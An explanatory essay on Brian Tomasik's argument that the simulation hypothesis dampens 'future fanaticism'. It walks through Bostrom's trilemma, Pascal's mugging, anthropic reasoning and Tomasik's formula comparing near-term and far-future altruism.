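# Brian Tomasik's essay "How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism"

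## The simulation argument, the far future and the origins of the essay

Brian Tomasik's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) is about how people who want to do as much good as possible should divide their effort between the next few decades and the next few billion years. Tomasik concludes that the answer changes a good deal if we might live in a computer simulation. Help we give now may count many times over, because simulated copies of us give it too, while most simulations probably stop before any far future arrives. By his rough estimate, helping the far future still does more good, but by a factor of about ten million, compared with 10^30 or more on a more naive estimate.

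Tomasik writes about how to reduce suffering, including that of wild animals. He addresses effective altruists, who try to work out with evidence and arithmetic where their money or labour does the most good. The Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, published the essay. According to the Center's web version, the first ideas date from 2013 and 2014, and Tomasik first wrote the piece on 13 June 2016 and last updated it on 15 March 2018. A bibliographic record lists the publication date as 23 August 2016.

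### Why the far future looms so large

Effective altruists usually compare actions by expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. By this rule, a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving a thousand lives is worth as much as saving ten people for certain. Actions with a tiny chance of success can therefore rank highest when the stakes are very large, as they are in the far future.

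The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) estimated how many lives the future could hold in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, that comes to at least 10^16 lives of normal length. If our descendants spread through space and run minds on computers, his lower bound rises to 10^52 lives, the figure that Tomasik quotes. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end this future early or ruin it for good. Even on the Earth-only figure, cutting that risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives in expectation. If the larger figure has only a 1% chance of being right, a cut of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point is worth 10^30 lives in expectation. (Bostrom gave this last result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20, but his own inputs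 give 10^30.) On these estimates, no programme that hands out food or bed nets could do as much expected good.

Tomasik uses "future fanaticism" for the view that near-term effects are negligible compared with far-future ones, except as a means to them. He took the word from a "fanaticism problem" that Bostrom had discussed in a paper on infinite ethics, and he thinks he probably held something like this view himself from about 2006 to 2013. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, later gave the priority of the far future a more careful form. Its central thesis is that, in the most important decisions we face today, any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future.

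Bostrom's calculations rest on the assumption that an extra life is usually good. Tomasik, by contrast, is a negative utilitarian. Like other utilitarians, he judges actions by their effects on everyone who can feel, but he gives reducing suffering priority over creating happiness. He would probably prefer that nobody colonized space at all. People with this outlook worry most about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, usually in the far future. One of Tomasik's examples is a civilization that runs detailed simulations of whole ecosystems, for science or entertainment, and so creates large numbers of simulated animals that suffer.

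The size of the future matters just as much to a negative utilitarian. If 10^52 lives could go badly, even a small chance of making them less bad has an enormous expected value. So a negative utilitarian can also be a future fanatic, with the aim of making the future less terrible. Tomasik's argument applies both to this person and to Bostrom's reader, who wants the future to last longer.

### Bostrom's three horns

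The simulation argument itself comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, who argued that at least one of three propositions must be true:

1. Almost no civilization at our level survives to a "posthuman" stage, at which it has most of the technology that physics allows.
2. Almost no posthuman civilization runs a significant number of ancestor simulations, detailed simulations of its own earlier history and of the minds in it.
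3. We almost certainly live in a simulation.

Bostrom assumes that a computer can have conscious experiences if it reproduces the workings of a brain in fine enough detail. He estimates that simulating every human mind in history would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second, so it could do this with less than a millionth of one second's work. A civilization with many such computers could run vast numbers of ancestor simulations using only a small fraction of its computing power.

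The rest is a head count. Let *p* be the fraction of civilizations that become posthuman, *i* the fraction of those that take an interest in ancestor simulations, and *n* the average number of simulations that an interested civilization runs. The fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then

*p* × *i* × *n* / (*p* × *i* × *n* + 1).

Suppose, for illustration, that one civilization in a hundred survives to reach the posthuman stage, that one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and that each interested one runs a billion. That gives 100,000 simulated people like us for every unsimulated one, so about 99.999% of people like us live in simulations. Since *n* could be enormous, the fraction stays close to one unless *p* or *i* is close to zero. These two cases are the first and second horns of the argument.

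Bostrom uses what he calls a bland principle of indifference to get from the numbers of simulated and unsimulated people to a belief about ourselves. If a fraction *x* of people like you live in simulations, and you have no evidence about which group you belong to, your credence that you live in one should be *x*. He recommends spreading one's credence roughly evenly over the argument's three possibilities, rather than concluding that we live in a simulation. Critics have attacked both these numbers and the inference from them, though Tomasik thinks even a modest probability of the third possibility is enough for his argument.

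Bostrom remarks in passing that simulating a posthuman civilization might take too much computing power, and this matters a great deal to Tomasik. A simulated civilization that became posthuman would want huge computers of its own, and whoever ran the simulation would have to supply the computing power for them. If that took more than they could spare, we should expect our simulators to switch us off at about the time we were ready to become posthuman. People in such a simulation would have a present much like ours but no far future.

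### Pascal's mugging and the leverage penalty

Many people distrust calculations based on 10^52 future lives for reasons unrelated to simulations. The journalist Dylan Matthews came away worried from a 2015 effective altruism conference at Google. In the Vox article excerpted in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), he reports hearing that even a minute chance of reducing the danger from AI beats any amount of poverty relief, and objects that one could defend almost anything this way. In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), he writes that a donation saves 10^35 lives in expectation if it cuts the odds of doom by one part in 10^17, but only a ten-trillionth of a life if it cuts them by one part in 10^65. He doubts that anyone can tell which of the two donations they are making.

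Tomasik compares this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the discussion site LessWrong. A stranger asks you for five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use powers from outside our universe to harm 3↑↑↑↑3 people. (The arrows are a notation for numbers far too large to write out.) You don't believe him, but unless the probability you assign to his claim is as small as the number is large, the expected harm outweighs the five dollars. Ordinary disbelief is nowhere near that strong, so under the expected-value rule you should pay.

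Tomasik calls future fanaticism "a pretty mild form" of Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky dislikes it when people apply that phrase to any charity with high stakes, whatever its chance of success. He has a point, because Tomasik himself thinks far-future work may be only a few orders of magnitude less likely to succeed than near-term work. But the suspicion about our own position does carry over from the mugging, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if we, of all the people who will ever live, could determine the fate of the rest.

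The economist Robin Hanson turned that suspicion into a rule. He proposed assigning a low probability to any random person being able to decide the fate of huge numbers of people, while leaving alone the probability that so many people are in danger. If N people exist, they cannot all have sole control over one another, so the chance that you are the one in control should shrink in proportion to N, which cancels out the size of the threat. Yudkowsky called this a "leverage penalty" and found a problem with it. With a googolplex of lives at stake, the penalty is so severe that you should keep disbelieving the stranger whatever he shows you, even if he tears open a fiery portal in the sky to prove his powers.

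Building on a suggestion of Yudkowsky's, Tomasik reaches a similar penalty by counting. A universe big enough to hold N people at the mercy of one real mugger is also big enough to hold a great many people who face liars, pranks and hallucinations, or who live in simulations designed to look like muggings. If the number of these fakes grows in proportion to N, the chance that your mugger is real is about *k*/N for some constant *k*. Multiplying this chance by the N lives at stake gives *k*, however large N is. The same reasoning applies to the fiery portal, since a world with enough computing power to make the threat real also has enough to fake it far more often.

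The reasoning about the mugger also applies to the far future. We seem to be among the few tens of billions of people who can influence what happens to 10^52 people. But for every real Earth at this stage of its history, there may be many simulated ones whose inhabitants mistakenly believe the same about themselves.

Tomasik says that his version has the effect of Hanson's penalty "organically rather than in a forced way", which is mostly fair. He needs no special rule about prior probabilities. One LessWrong commenter complained that Hanson's rule treats "person" as a basic category of the universe. Tomasik avoids this problem because he counts only copies, meaning physical systems, biological or simulated, whose decisions exactly mirror yours. But his argument needs the number of simulated copies to grow in proportion to the size of the future, and that is a guess about what advanced civilizations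 will do with their computers. If they lose interest in our century as they grow richer, most of the penalty disappears.

Copies also multiply the good you do by helping people now, an effect that Hanson's rule does not include. Yudkowsky had observed that if your present experience occurs in 10^20 ancestor simulations for every time it occurs in basement reality (the level that nobody is simulating), your probable influence on the future is diluted. Tomasik replies that you should think of yourself as all of your copies at once, since they choose whatever you choose. Suppose there are a thousand simulated Earths besides the real one, and you pay for a stranger's painkillers. A thousand copies of you do the same, and 1,001 strangers feel better. If you spend the money on the far future instead, only the copy in basement reality can have an effect, because the simulated Earths have no far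 future.

### From "live for today" to "help today"

Hanson had drawn practical conclusions from the idea that we might live in a simulation long before this. In March 2001, after reading a draft of Bostrom's paper, he put his essay *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001) online. Hanson (2001) told a mailing list that he had never seen anyone take the idea seriously enough to ask how one should live. In the essay, he reasons that our choices should reflect a weighted average over all the worlds we might be in. If few simulations run through the whole of human history, our world is more likely to end soon than it would otherwise be, and we should care less about humanity's future and "live more for today". Bostrom (2001) replied on the list the same day that simulators would probably often end a simulation once it became posthuman, because it would then take a lot of resources to run.

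Hanson was advising people with ordinary wants, such as a long life and a good reputation, so he also tells them to be entertaining and to keep any famous people nearby happy. His second reason for living differently is hard to reconcile with altruism. He gives the example of a simulation that covers a single party on a single night. A guest there has no reason to save for retirement, but also no reason to help the poor in Ethiopia, because that simulation contains no Ethiopia. Tomasik can use the point about retirement, but the point about Ethiopia threatens his argument, since near-term help is multiplied only across simulations that contain the people or animals who need it.

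Twelve years later, on 13 May 2013, Pablo Stafforini (2013) published the post that set Tomasik thinking, *The simulation argument and human extinction*, on the utilitarian forum Felicifia. Stafforini considered each of Bostrom's horns in turn. If the first is true, we are doomed soon anyway, and efforts to prevent extinction achieve little. If the third is true, the simulators will probably restart the simulation soon after we kill ourselves. Extinction is about as bad as utilitarians usually suppose only if the second is true. A user called Hedonic Treader replied within three hours that, more generally, evidence that your reality will be short-lived is a reason to favour the near future over the far future.

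Another user, Aron Vallinder, pointed out a flaw in using this argument to guide action. If each horn has a probability of one third, he wrote, the value of preventing extinction falls to a third of your original estimate. A third of an astronomical value is still astronomical. Tomasik quotes a similar quip by Michael Vassar, that a man who believes he is Napoleon should act as Napoleon would, even though everyone else with that belief is in an asylum, because a lot depends on what he does in the unlikely case that he is right. Vallinder's reply seems to me decisive against Stafforini's argument as it stood.

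 It shrinks the far future's side of the comparison by a modest factor and leaves the near-term side where it was.

Jonah Sinick, a college friend of Tomasik's who had worked as a research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, supplied the missing half of the idea. In June 2013 he published *A personal history of involvement with effective altruism* on LessWrong, where commenters discussed whether GiveWell should have shown that fighting malaria leads to astronomical benefits. Sinick offered a reason to think that fighting malaria might have such benefits that didn't depend on the far future.

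Sinick began with the doomsday argument, which treats each of us as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. If humanity had a vast future, we would be improbably early, so the argument implies that extinction is probably near. Sinick wrote that this is strange because nothing else seems to point to an early extinction. One way to reconcile the two is to suppose that we live in one of many simulations and that ours will end soon. He then applied timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposal that you should choose as though you were settling the choice of everyone who reasons as you do. If the people in all these simulations are similar enough, ordinary help has astronomical benefits after all. Sinick said that a real chance of such benefits sets a minimum standard that any far-future project has to beat, but he did not say that they exceed the benefits of far-future work.

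This avoids Vallinder's objection because the near-term side of the comparison now grows with the number of simulations. Tomasik replied in the same thread that he still thought the far future probably dominated, though by much less than he had once believed. He added a short calculation in which the two sides were equal on some plausible inputs.

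## Tomasik's calculation, step by step

Tomasik posted a short calculation under Sinick's essay that already contains most of the idea. He counted everyone alive in 2014 as one unit of people and let the far future contain N units. He assumed that a fraction *f* of those future people live in simulations and believe they are on Earth around 2014. He took future experiences to be *i* times as intense as ours, and used *e* to discount for how easily attempts to help the far future go wrong.

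For every real Earth of 2014 there are N × *f* simulated ones, so your chance of living on the real one is about 1/(N × *f*). If you help people now, you can affect one unit of people. If you aim at the far future, you can affect N units, worth N × *i* × *e*, but only if your Earth is the real one. Multiplying that value by the chance that your Earth is real gives *i* × *e* / *f*, because N cancels out. Tomasik tried *i* = 10^2, *e* = 10^-6 and *f* = 10^-4, which give exactly 1, so helping people now and aiming at the far future have equal value.

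### The essay's model

In the essay that the Center on Long-Term Risk published, Tomasik rebuilt this calculation to cover animals and digital minds as well as people. He measures experience in sent-years, where one sent-year is a year in the life of a typical biological human. If a fly has a hundredth of a human's sentience, a hundred flies living for a year also add up to one sent-year. The model has five quantities:

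- E is the number of sent-years on Earth in the next century or two, animals included.
- N is the average number of sent-years that a civilization about to colonize space will go on to compute. Some of these civilizations die out first, and they pull the average down.
- F is the fraction of all computed sent-years spent on full simulations of planets that are close to colonizing space. A simulation is full if it contains most of the people and animals who seem to exist there, in reasonable detail.
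- T is how much more it matters to influence one sent-year of far-future experience than one of present experience. It exceeds 1 if future minds feel more intensely, or if we can shape the experience of a programmed mind more than that of an animal.
- D is the discount for how much harder it is to help a being in the far future than in the near term.

Tomasik's example of near-term work is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there. His example of far-future work is spreading the idea that it is wrong to simulate ecosystems in detail. He pretends that each affects only the period it is meant to affect. But gravel lawns also have some effect on the far future, which is one reason he doubts that any charity is 10^30 times better than another.

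He also assumes that far-future work achieves something only in basement reality, because few simulators would supply the computing power to simulate the far future. Near-term work can also achieve something in a simulation, if the simulation runs for a few decades and includes the animals.

A cartoon in the essay shows how the pieces fit together. Each square in it stands for as much experience as Earth contains in the near term. One in four of the civilizations about to colonize space is human, and the average civilization computes 6.5 squares, so four of them compute 26. Three of those 26 squares are simulated Earths. With one real Earth and three simulated ones, your chance of being on the real one is 1/4. Near-term work can affect one square, and far-future work can affect 6.5 squares with a probability of 1/4, so

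L/S = 1/4 × 6.5 × T × D ≈ 1.6 × T × D.

L/S is the expected value of far-future-focused action divided by that of short-term action, so the far future wins whenever it is above 1.

The general formula takes only a few more steps. An average civilization spends N × F sent-years on simulated planets, and each planet contains about E, so there are N × F / E simulated planets for every real one. Your chance of being on a real planet is therefore 1 / (1 + N × F / E). Far-future work on a real planet is worth N × T × D, and near-term work is worth E. Putting these together,

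L/S = (N × T × D / E) / (1 + N × F / E) = T × D / (E/N + F).

The cartoon gives the same result if simulators copy the other three home planets as often as they copy Earth. Twelve of the 26 squares then hold simulated planets, so F is 12/26, while E/N is 4/26. Their sum is 16/26, and dividing T × D by that gives 1.6 × T × D.

Tomasik's own derivation is longer because he starts by counting only simulated humans who think they are on Earth. To get from that count to F, he assumes that simulators copy each kind of civilization in proportion to how common it is. He also assumes that the dominant species on a typical planet has about the same share of its planet's experience as humans have of Earth's. If simulators find Earth unusually interesting, we have more copies than the formula implies, and near-term help is worth more.

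E/N is tiny if the future is large, perhaps below 10^-30. If F is much larger than that, adding E/N barely changes it, so L/S is approximately T × D / F. A future a billion times larger would contain a billion times more valuable experience to influence, but also a billion times more simulated planets for each real one, so the two effects cancel. The fanatic's usual argument, that a big enough future outweighs everything else, therefore fails in this model.

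### One person, or all of your copies

So far the reasoning has been about a single person who doesn't know whether they live in a simulation, and it combines the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with causal decision theory. Under SSA, you give each possible world its ordinary probability, then treat yourself as a random draw from that world's observers in a chosen reference class. Tomasik's reference class is humans who think they are on Earth before space colonization. Under causal decision theory, you count only what your own action causes. On this reading, near-term help is worth as much as before, and the far future counts for less because you probably can't affect it.

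Tomasik prefers to think of himself as all of his copies at once. He had adopted this view by February 2015, in an update to *Anthropics without Reference Classes* that drew on ideas from Stuart Armstrong and Wei Dai. If several computers run the same program, he writes, "you" can mean either one of the machines or the program. He thinks the program is the better candidate because it makes the choice. On that view, the question of whether you live in a simulation has no single answer, since some of your copies do and others don't.

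This reading gives the same ratio, but it quadruples the value of near-term help instead of cutting the far future's value to a quarter, as the single-person reading does. In the cartoon, if all four of your copies work on the far future, only the one on the real Earth achieves anything, and the value is 6.5 × T × D, with no discount for the chance of living in a simulation. If all four work on the near term, they help four Earths instead of one. Dividing 6.5 × T × D by 4 gives 1.6 × T × D, as before.

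Exact copies may not exist, for instance because brains depend on quantum effects that would take too much computation to simulate. Tomasik therefore tries a case in which all simulated humans run one program, real humans run a slightly different one, and neither group can tell which it is. Assigning each program a probability of 1/2 multiplies both sides of the ratio by 1/2, so the factor cancels. If every simulated human runs a different program, the single-person calculation applies. He gets the same L/S each time, but says he hasn't checked every case and is unsure how to divide the probability between indistinguishable programs.

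### The numbers

Tomasik sets D at 10^-3 by multiplying two discounts. The first reflects uncertainty about whether far-future work does good or harm. He thinks one could be 75% confident that an action will reduce wild-animal populations in the short run, which leaves a 25% chance of increasing them, for a net 50%. On many far-future questions his confidence is more like 53%, for a net 6%, which he treats as about a tenfold discount. The second discount, of about a hundred, reflects the possibility that later generations will overturn our decisions, and that advanced AI may not inherit human values or keep them stable for millions of years. He notes that people who want to prevent extinction may need a smaller discount here, because a prevented extinction doesn't drift as values do.

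Tomasik chooses 10^4 for T. Many simulations, especially scientific ones, would contain ordinary feelings, but some might contain extremely intense ones. If 0.01% of future sent-years are 10^8 times as intense as life on Earth, they alone bring the average to 10^4.

F is the hardest to guess. Tomasik says it could be close to 1 or below 10^-15. He supposes that one sent-year in 10,000 goes to ancestor simulations of some kind, which would be the expected share if there were a 0.05% chance that posthumans devote 20% of their sent-years to them. He assumes that only 1% of those sent-years go to the period just before space colonization, since simulators may also want to study the origin of life, prehistory or the years after advanced AI. That makes F 10^-6.

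He deliberately sets these values higher than he thinks most likely, because a few extreme possibilities can dominate an expected value. With them,

L/S = 10^4 × 10^-3 / 10^-6 = 10^7.

The earlier tie has become a factor of ten million in favour of the far future because Tomasik changed his inputs. Compared with the figures in his LessWrong comment, the discount is a thousand times milder, future experience counts a hundred times more, and simulations like ours are a hundred times rarer. Together, these changes account for the entire 10^7. Nobody had measured any of these quantities in the meantime, so the result is best read as a record of Tomasik's guesses in 2016. He says that other plausible inputs could have put it below 1.

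The comparison with a world without simulations is sturdier. With T × D fixed at 10, L/S depends on the size of the future as follows:

| Size of the future (N/E) | L/S if F = 0 | L/S if F = 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 10^4 | about 10^4 |
| 10^6 | 10^7 | 5 × 10^6 |
| 10^9 | 10^10 | about 10^7 |
| 10^30 | 10^31 | 10^7 |
| 10^50 | 10^51 | 10^7 |

For a future 10^30 times as large as the present, simulations reduce the far future's advantage from a factor of 10^31 to 10^7. At Tomasik's values of T and D, they can't reverse it, because F is a fraction and can't exceed 1. Even if nearly all future experience consisted of simulated planets like ours, the far future would still have an advantage of about a factor of 10.

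Reversing the verdict requires changing T or D. With Tomasik's values for T and F, the near term wins only if D is below 10^-10, a discount ten million times harsher than his. Whether our ignorance of the far future justifies that is a separate dispute. Tomasik says that without D the far future would clearly win. A civilization cannot spend more sent-years on simulated planets than it computes in total, so near-term help can beat far-future work only by being more reliable.

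The result also depends on T. One commenter under *Thresholds #1: what does good look like for longtermism?*, an EA Forum post about cost-effectiveness, complained that T, D and F seem heavily interdependent. The worry is reasonable for T and F, because a future full of historical simulations would contain mostly ordinary feelings. Tomasik's T would still hold in that future, since it depends on only one ten-thousandth of all experience being extremely intense. But anyone who doubts that such intense experience will exist should put T closer to 1. At T = 1, with his D, near-term help does more good whenever F is above one in a thousand.

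### What if we might not be in a simulation?

Vallinder objected to Stafforini that a third of an astronomical value is still astronomical, and he thought this would hold for any reasonable division of credence among the horns of Bostrom's trilemma. The objection may seem to apply here as well. A comment under *Thresholds #1* raises the same difficulty, arguing that although we may live in a short-lived simulation, we might also live in a long-lived world, and unless that is extremely unlikely, its stakes will dominate the calculation.

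An example that is not in Tomasik's essay shows when this works. Suppose there is a 1% chance that nobody ever simulates planets like ours, so that F = 0 (the empty world), and a 99% chance that F = 10^-6 (the crowded world). The future is 10^30 times as large as the present, and T and D have Tomasik's values. The crowded world has 10^24 simulated Earths for every real one. The benefit of near-term work on a single Earth counts as 1.

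For a single person who uses SSA, near-term work is worth 1 in either world. Far-future work is worth 10^31 in the empty world, where they are certainly on the real Earth, and 10^7 in the crowded one. The average value of far-future work is about 1% of 10^31, so L/S is about 10^29. Vallinder is right that the simulation argument barely matters for this person.

For someone who chooses as all of their copies, far-future work is worth 10^31 in both worlds, because each has a real Earth. Near-term work is worth 1 in the empty world and about 10^24 in the crowded one, for an average of roughly 10^24. L/S is therefore about 10^7. The 1% chance of an empty world barely changes this ratio, because it leaves the value of far-future work the same and lowers the average value of near-term work by only 1%.

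The single person can also arrive at 10^7 by using the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under SIA, you reason as if you were randomly drawn from all the observers who might exist, so you give more weight to worlds with more observers. The crowded world has 10^24 times as many people in your position, which cuts the 1% credence in the empty world to about 10^-26. Multiplying that by 10^31 gives about 10^5, and L/S is again about 10^7.

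SIA, however, requires you to be almost certain that simulations are common merely because there would then be more people like you. Philosophers call this the presumptuous philosopher problem, because it lets a philosopher draw conclusions about the size of the universe without doing any science. The all-copies reading avoids this by leaving the credence at 1% and changing only how much is at stake in each world.

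Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011) uses the Sleeping Beauty puzzle to explain why the two approaches agree. Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the earlier waking. On waking, she gives heads a probability of 1/2 under SSA and 1/3 under SIA. Armstrong instead asks how much she should pay, each time she wakes, for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails. If she adds up the gains from all her wakings, tails counts double, and she should pay up to 67p, as under SIA. If she averages the gains, she should pay up to 50p, as under SSA. She can work out both prices without deciding how likely she is to be in any particular waking.

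This matters for Tomasik's readers because most utilitarians, whether they care about happiness or suffering, add up welfare across individuals. If they also accept that their copies' choices are linked to their own, they should act as if crowded worlds deserved extra weight. A causal decision theorist can reject that link, since nobody causes their copies to do anything. Armstrong says that following the full theory, which also covers agents who aren't identical, brings certain gains, but he doesn't claim that it is the ideal way to decide.

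Using SIA and also counting all of one's copies would be a mistake. Tomasik credits Adrian Hutter with pointing this out, and gives an example in which God tosses a biased coin and makes one copy of you if it lands heads or two if it lands tails. Each copy gains one point for guessing the coin correctly. If heads has a probability of 3/4, guessing heads earns the copies a combined 0.75 points on average, and guessing tails earns 0.5. Someone who counts both copies' points and also uses SIA to double the odds of tails will wrongly guess tails.

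The same error would matter here if simulations were unlikely. If the odds were reversed, so that the crowded world had a probability of only 1%, the all-copies reading would give an L/S of 10^9. Adding SIA on top would bring it back to 10^7, which is a hundred times too favourable to the near term. Tomasik says that his argument needs only a modest probability of simulations, such as 1% or 0.01%, but a lower probability raises L/S. At 0.01% it is 10^11, still far below 10^31.

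In his 2013 answer on Stafforini's thread, Tomasik suggested another solution for the single person. If every possible universe exists, the empty and crowded worlds are both real, and someone picked at random from everyone in your position will almost always be in a simulation. SSA then gives much the same answer as SIA. But few people are confident that every possible universe exists, and Tomasik conceded that he might be wrong about it.

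The commenter under *Thresholds #1* then pointed out that the conclusion depends on assuming our choices are correlated with those of many people in short-lived simulations. Tomasik accepts this in the essay. He grants that the defence of future fanaticism might work for someone who identifies with just one of their copies, but thinks such a person has misunderstood what they are choosing.

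## Disputes about how many simulations there are and whether they count

The least certain number in Tomasik's formula is F, the fraction of all computed experience that goes to full simulations of planets like ours. Much of the discussion under *Thresholds #1* is about F. One commenter thinks F is probably so small that the simulation argument makes no difference. Another thinks nobody can put a number on it.

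### Is F close to zero?

The first commenter argues that if the future is worth 10^30 times as much as this century, then nearly all the experience that simulators compute probably belongs to the far future too, and hardly any to planets that have yet to colonize space. If the future contains 10^30 sent-years and F is 10^-16, saving one life would save about 10^14 copies of that person. But the commenter expects F to be about as small as E/N, which would leave roughly one copy.

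A plausible reason for the two to match is that simulators may want a fixed number of simulations, not a fixed share of their computers' time. Historians with a thousand good simulations of the twenty-first century might have no use for a million more, however cheap they became. If there are *k* full simulations for every real planet, F equals *k* × E/N, and Tomasik's formula becomes

L/S = T × D × (N/E) / (1 + *k*).

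If *k* is 1,000, the future is 10^30 times the size of the present, and T × D is Tomasik's 10, then L/S is about 10^28 and the size of the future no longer cancels out.

The essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site includes a similar scenario, in which civilizations have so much computing power that they need only a tiny part of it to simulate every early planet they could want to explore. Tomasik replies that a few civilizations might value ancestor simulations for their own sake and so never have enough of them. F is then at least the share of all computing power that these civilizations hold, multiplied by the fraction of it they spend on such simulations. He guesses that the result is no smaller than 10^-15 or 10^-20, since at least one of the 10^10 or so people alive today would probably want such simulations for their own sake. This is thin evidence, because such people make a difference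 only if they end up controlling some of the computers.

For a future 10^30 times as large as the present, with T × D at 10, the possibilities compare as follows:

| F | What it would mean | L/S |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | Tomasik's estimate | 10^7 |
| 10^-15 | The higher of his two lower bounds | 10^16 |
| 10^-20 | The lower of his two lower bounds | 10^21 |
| 10^-30 | One full simulation per real planet | 5 × 10^30 |
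| 0 | No full simulations | 10^31 |

At F = 10^-20, simulations cut the far future's advantage by a factor of ten billion, but this would hardly change a future fanatic's priorities. So the lower bound adds little to the case for near-term help.

Uncertainty about F has a much larger effect. For someone who chooses as all of their copies, the value of near-term help grows in proportion to F, so it depends on the average of F over all the possibilities, which a few large values can dominate. Someone who is 99.9999% sure that F is negligible, and gives the remaining one-in-a-million chance to Tomasik's 10^-6, has an average F of 10^-12 and an L/S of 10^13. To keep the average down at 10^-30, they would have to give Tomasik's figure a probability of about 10^-24. Tomasik thinks it unreasonable to be that confident about what advanced civilizations will do, and it is hard to disagree with him.

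In a separate online exchange, one person allowed that simulations might change the numbers by a factor of 10^12 but said that long-term effects would still dominate. Another replied that the factor might be 10^31, assuming that future civilizations can create 10^50 lives and have a 0.1% chance of using 0.01% of that capacity for ancestor simulations. That gives an expected 10^43 lives' worth of computing, or 10^31 simulations if each uses as much as 10^12 lives. The arithmetic is correct, but it multiplies only the near-term side. In Tomasik's terms, F is 10^-7 and N/E is 10^38, so with his T and D the far future still matters more by a factor of 10^8. Its advantage is larger if much of the computing is used for scenery. Earth has only about 10^10 people, and if they were the only ones who felt anything, the advantage would be a factor of 10^10.

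### What could we know about simulators?

The other commenter objects that F has no meaningful value. People have already run enormous numbers of simulations in the form of video games, and hardly any resemble human history. The most common simulated being so far is probably something like a background character in World of Warcraft or a zergling, one of the swarming aliens in StarCraft. A zergling that looked around would find a flat world and a body of about 38 by 94 pixels, which would be its "atoms". It could not work out from these what human beings are like, let alone why they play games. We might understand just as little about whoever simulates us, and even less about their simulators, if they have any. Games also tend to show exciting moments, such as battles, rather than people typing in offices about existential risk. The commenter concludes that any value of F rests on arbitrary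 assumptions, so the formula can't guide anyone.

This is a good objection to any precise figure, but it doesn't support future fanaticism. The claim that the far future matters 10^30 times as much requires F to be almost zero, which is also a claim about what simulators do. The commenter doesn't make that claim, and distrusts far-future work for a different reason, because they expect the probability of a huge benefit to shrink faster than the benefit grows. Another commenter says that the philosopher David Thorstad calls this "rapid diminution". Anyone who believes it can reject future fanaticism without mentioning simulations.

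Tomasik grants that simulation arguments are weird, but he replies that future fanatics already hold another weird belief, that we can steer a posthuman superintelligence whose computers fill a supercluster of galaxies. Bostrom's argument also starts from what our own descendants might do with their computers. This is more familiar than the zergling's world, since we know a little about the interests of people like us.

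MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, used those interests to argue that simulations of our period would be especially common. Academics study the industrial revolution much more than fourth-century Indonesia, and our descendants would presumably also concentrate on the periods that mattered most. So if we seem to live at the most influential time ever, that is evidence that we live in a simulation, where the case for preventing extinction is much weaker. MacAskill was reluctant to rely on this argument and preferred duller explanations, such as that some arguments for our importance are not very strong. He also wrote that we understand very little about what it is best to do in a simulation. Tomasik had tried to answer that question three years earlier, and a commenter on MacAskill's post linked the same day to a LessWrong link post about Tomasik's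 essay.

Tomasik assumed that only 1% of ancestor simulations cover the period just before space colonization. If MacAskill's reasoning raised that share to 100%, F would be 10^-4 and L/S would fall to 10^5.

*Our Reality*, another online post, proposes a less familiar motive, that of a superintelligent AI that wants only to make paperclips and expects to meet rival AIs in space. To decide how many resources to put into weapons, or what trades to offer, the AI needs to know what its rivals are likely to want. There are far fewer possible kinds of evolved mind than of artificial mind, so it makes sense for the AI to start by simulating evolved species, which might build the rivals. This would produce a great many worlds like ours. But the post also suggests that many of the people in them might not be conscious, and simulations in which most people aren't conscious don't count toward F.

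### How long simulations last

Tomasik assumes that most simulations end within decades, centuries or millennia. If they ran for billions of years, the people in them would have a far future to influence. He imagines a basement civilization that runs two simulations, each a fifth as large as its own history. Work on the far future would then have benefits in the basement and in both simulations, equivalent in total to 1.4 real futures. But if the years before space colonization make up only 10^-20 of the experience in each simulation, F is no more than 10^-20, and the objection becomes the same as the one that F is tiny.

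Simulated futures can't add much to what is at stake in the far future, because a civilization cannot simulate more experience than its computers can produce. One layer of simulations at most doubles the stakes, and Tomasik thinks an extra 1% is more realistic.

Short simulations can use a tiny share of the computing and still contain nearly all copies of us. Suppose a civilization will have 10^30 times as much experience as Earth has this century. It spends half of its computing on one very long simulation and a millionth on simulations that stop at about our time. The long simulation simulates our century once, and the short ones do so 10^24 times in total.

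Tomasik's evidence that simulators would run short simulations is mostly analogy. Most computer processes and companies last a short time, and a few last much longer. He adds that a long simulation drifts away from real history as errors build up, so simulators who want to test particular starting conditions have a reason to stop early. They also have to prevent their simulated people from running simulations without limit. Tomasik quotes a passage in which each simulation contains a million more, so that after sixteen generations there are 10^96 simulations in a universe that can hold only 10^92 bits of information.

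Simulators with unlimited computing power would not have this problem. They could run every possible history of a universe like ours from beginning to end, then look up the parts that interested them. Tomasik replies that the civilizations inside those histories would probably run simulations too, and that most of our copies would live in these inner simulations. The outermost simulators would be like a god who starts the world and then leaves it alone. This reply works only if the inner civilizations run many short simulations, so it doesn't avoid the dispute about F.

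People in a short simulation might also affect the far future by teaching their simulators something. Tomasik doubts it, because an advanced AI could do research far better than a planet of humans. Each simulation would also add only about as much information as one response to a survey of 5,000 people, and the simulators might have goals that we would hate to serve.

Few simulations of any length would exist if almost every civilization died out before it could run them. But N is an average over all civilizations, so extinction would have to be nearly universal to change the result. If only one civilization in a billion survived, N might fall from 10^30 times E to 10^21 times E. E/N would still be far below 10^-6, so the size of the future would cancel out and L/S would stay at 10^7.

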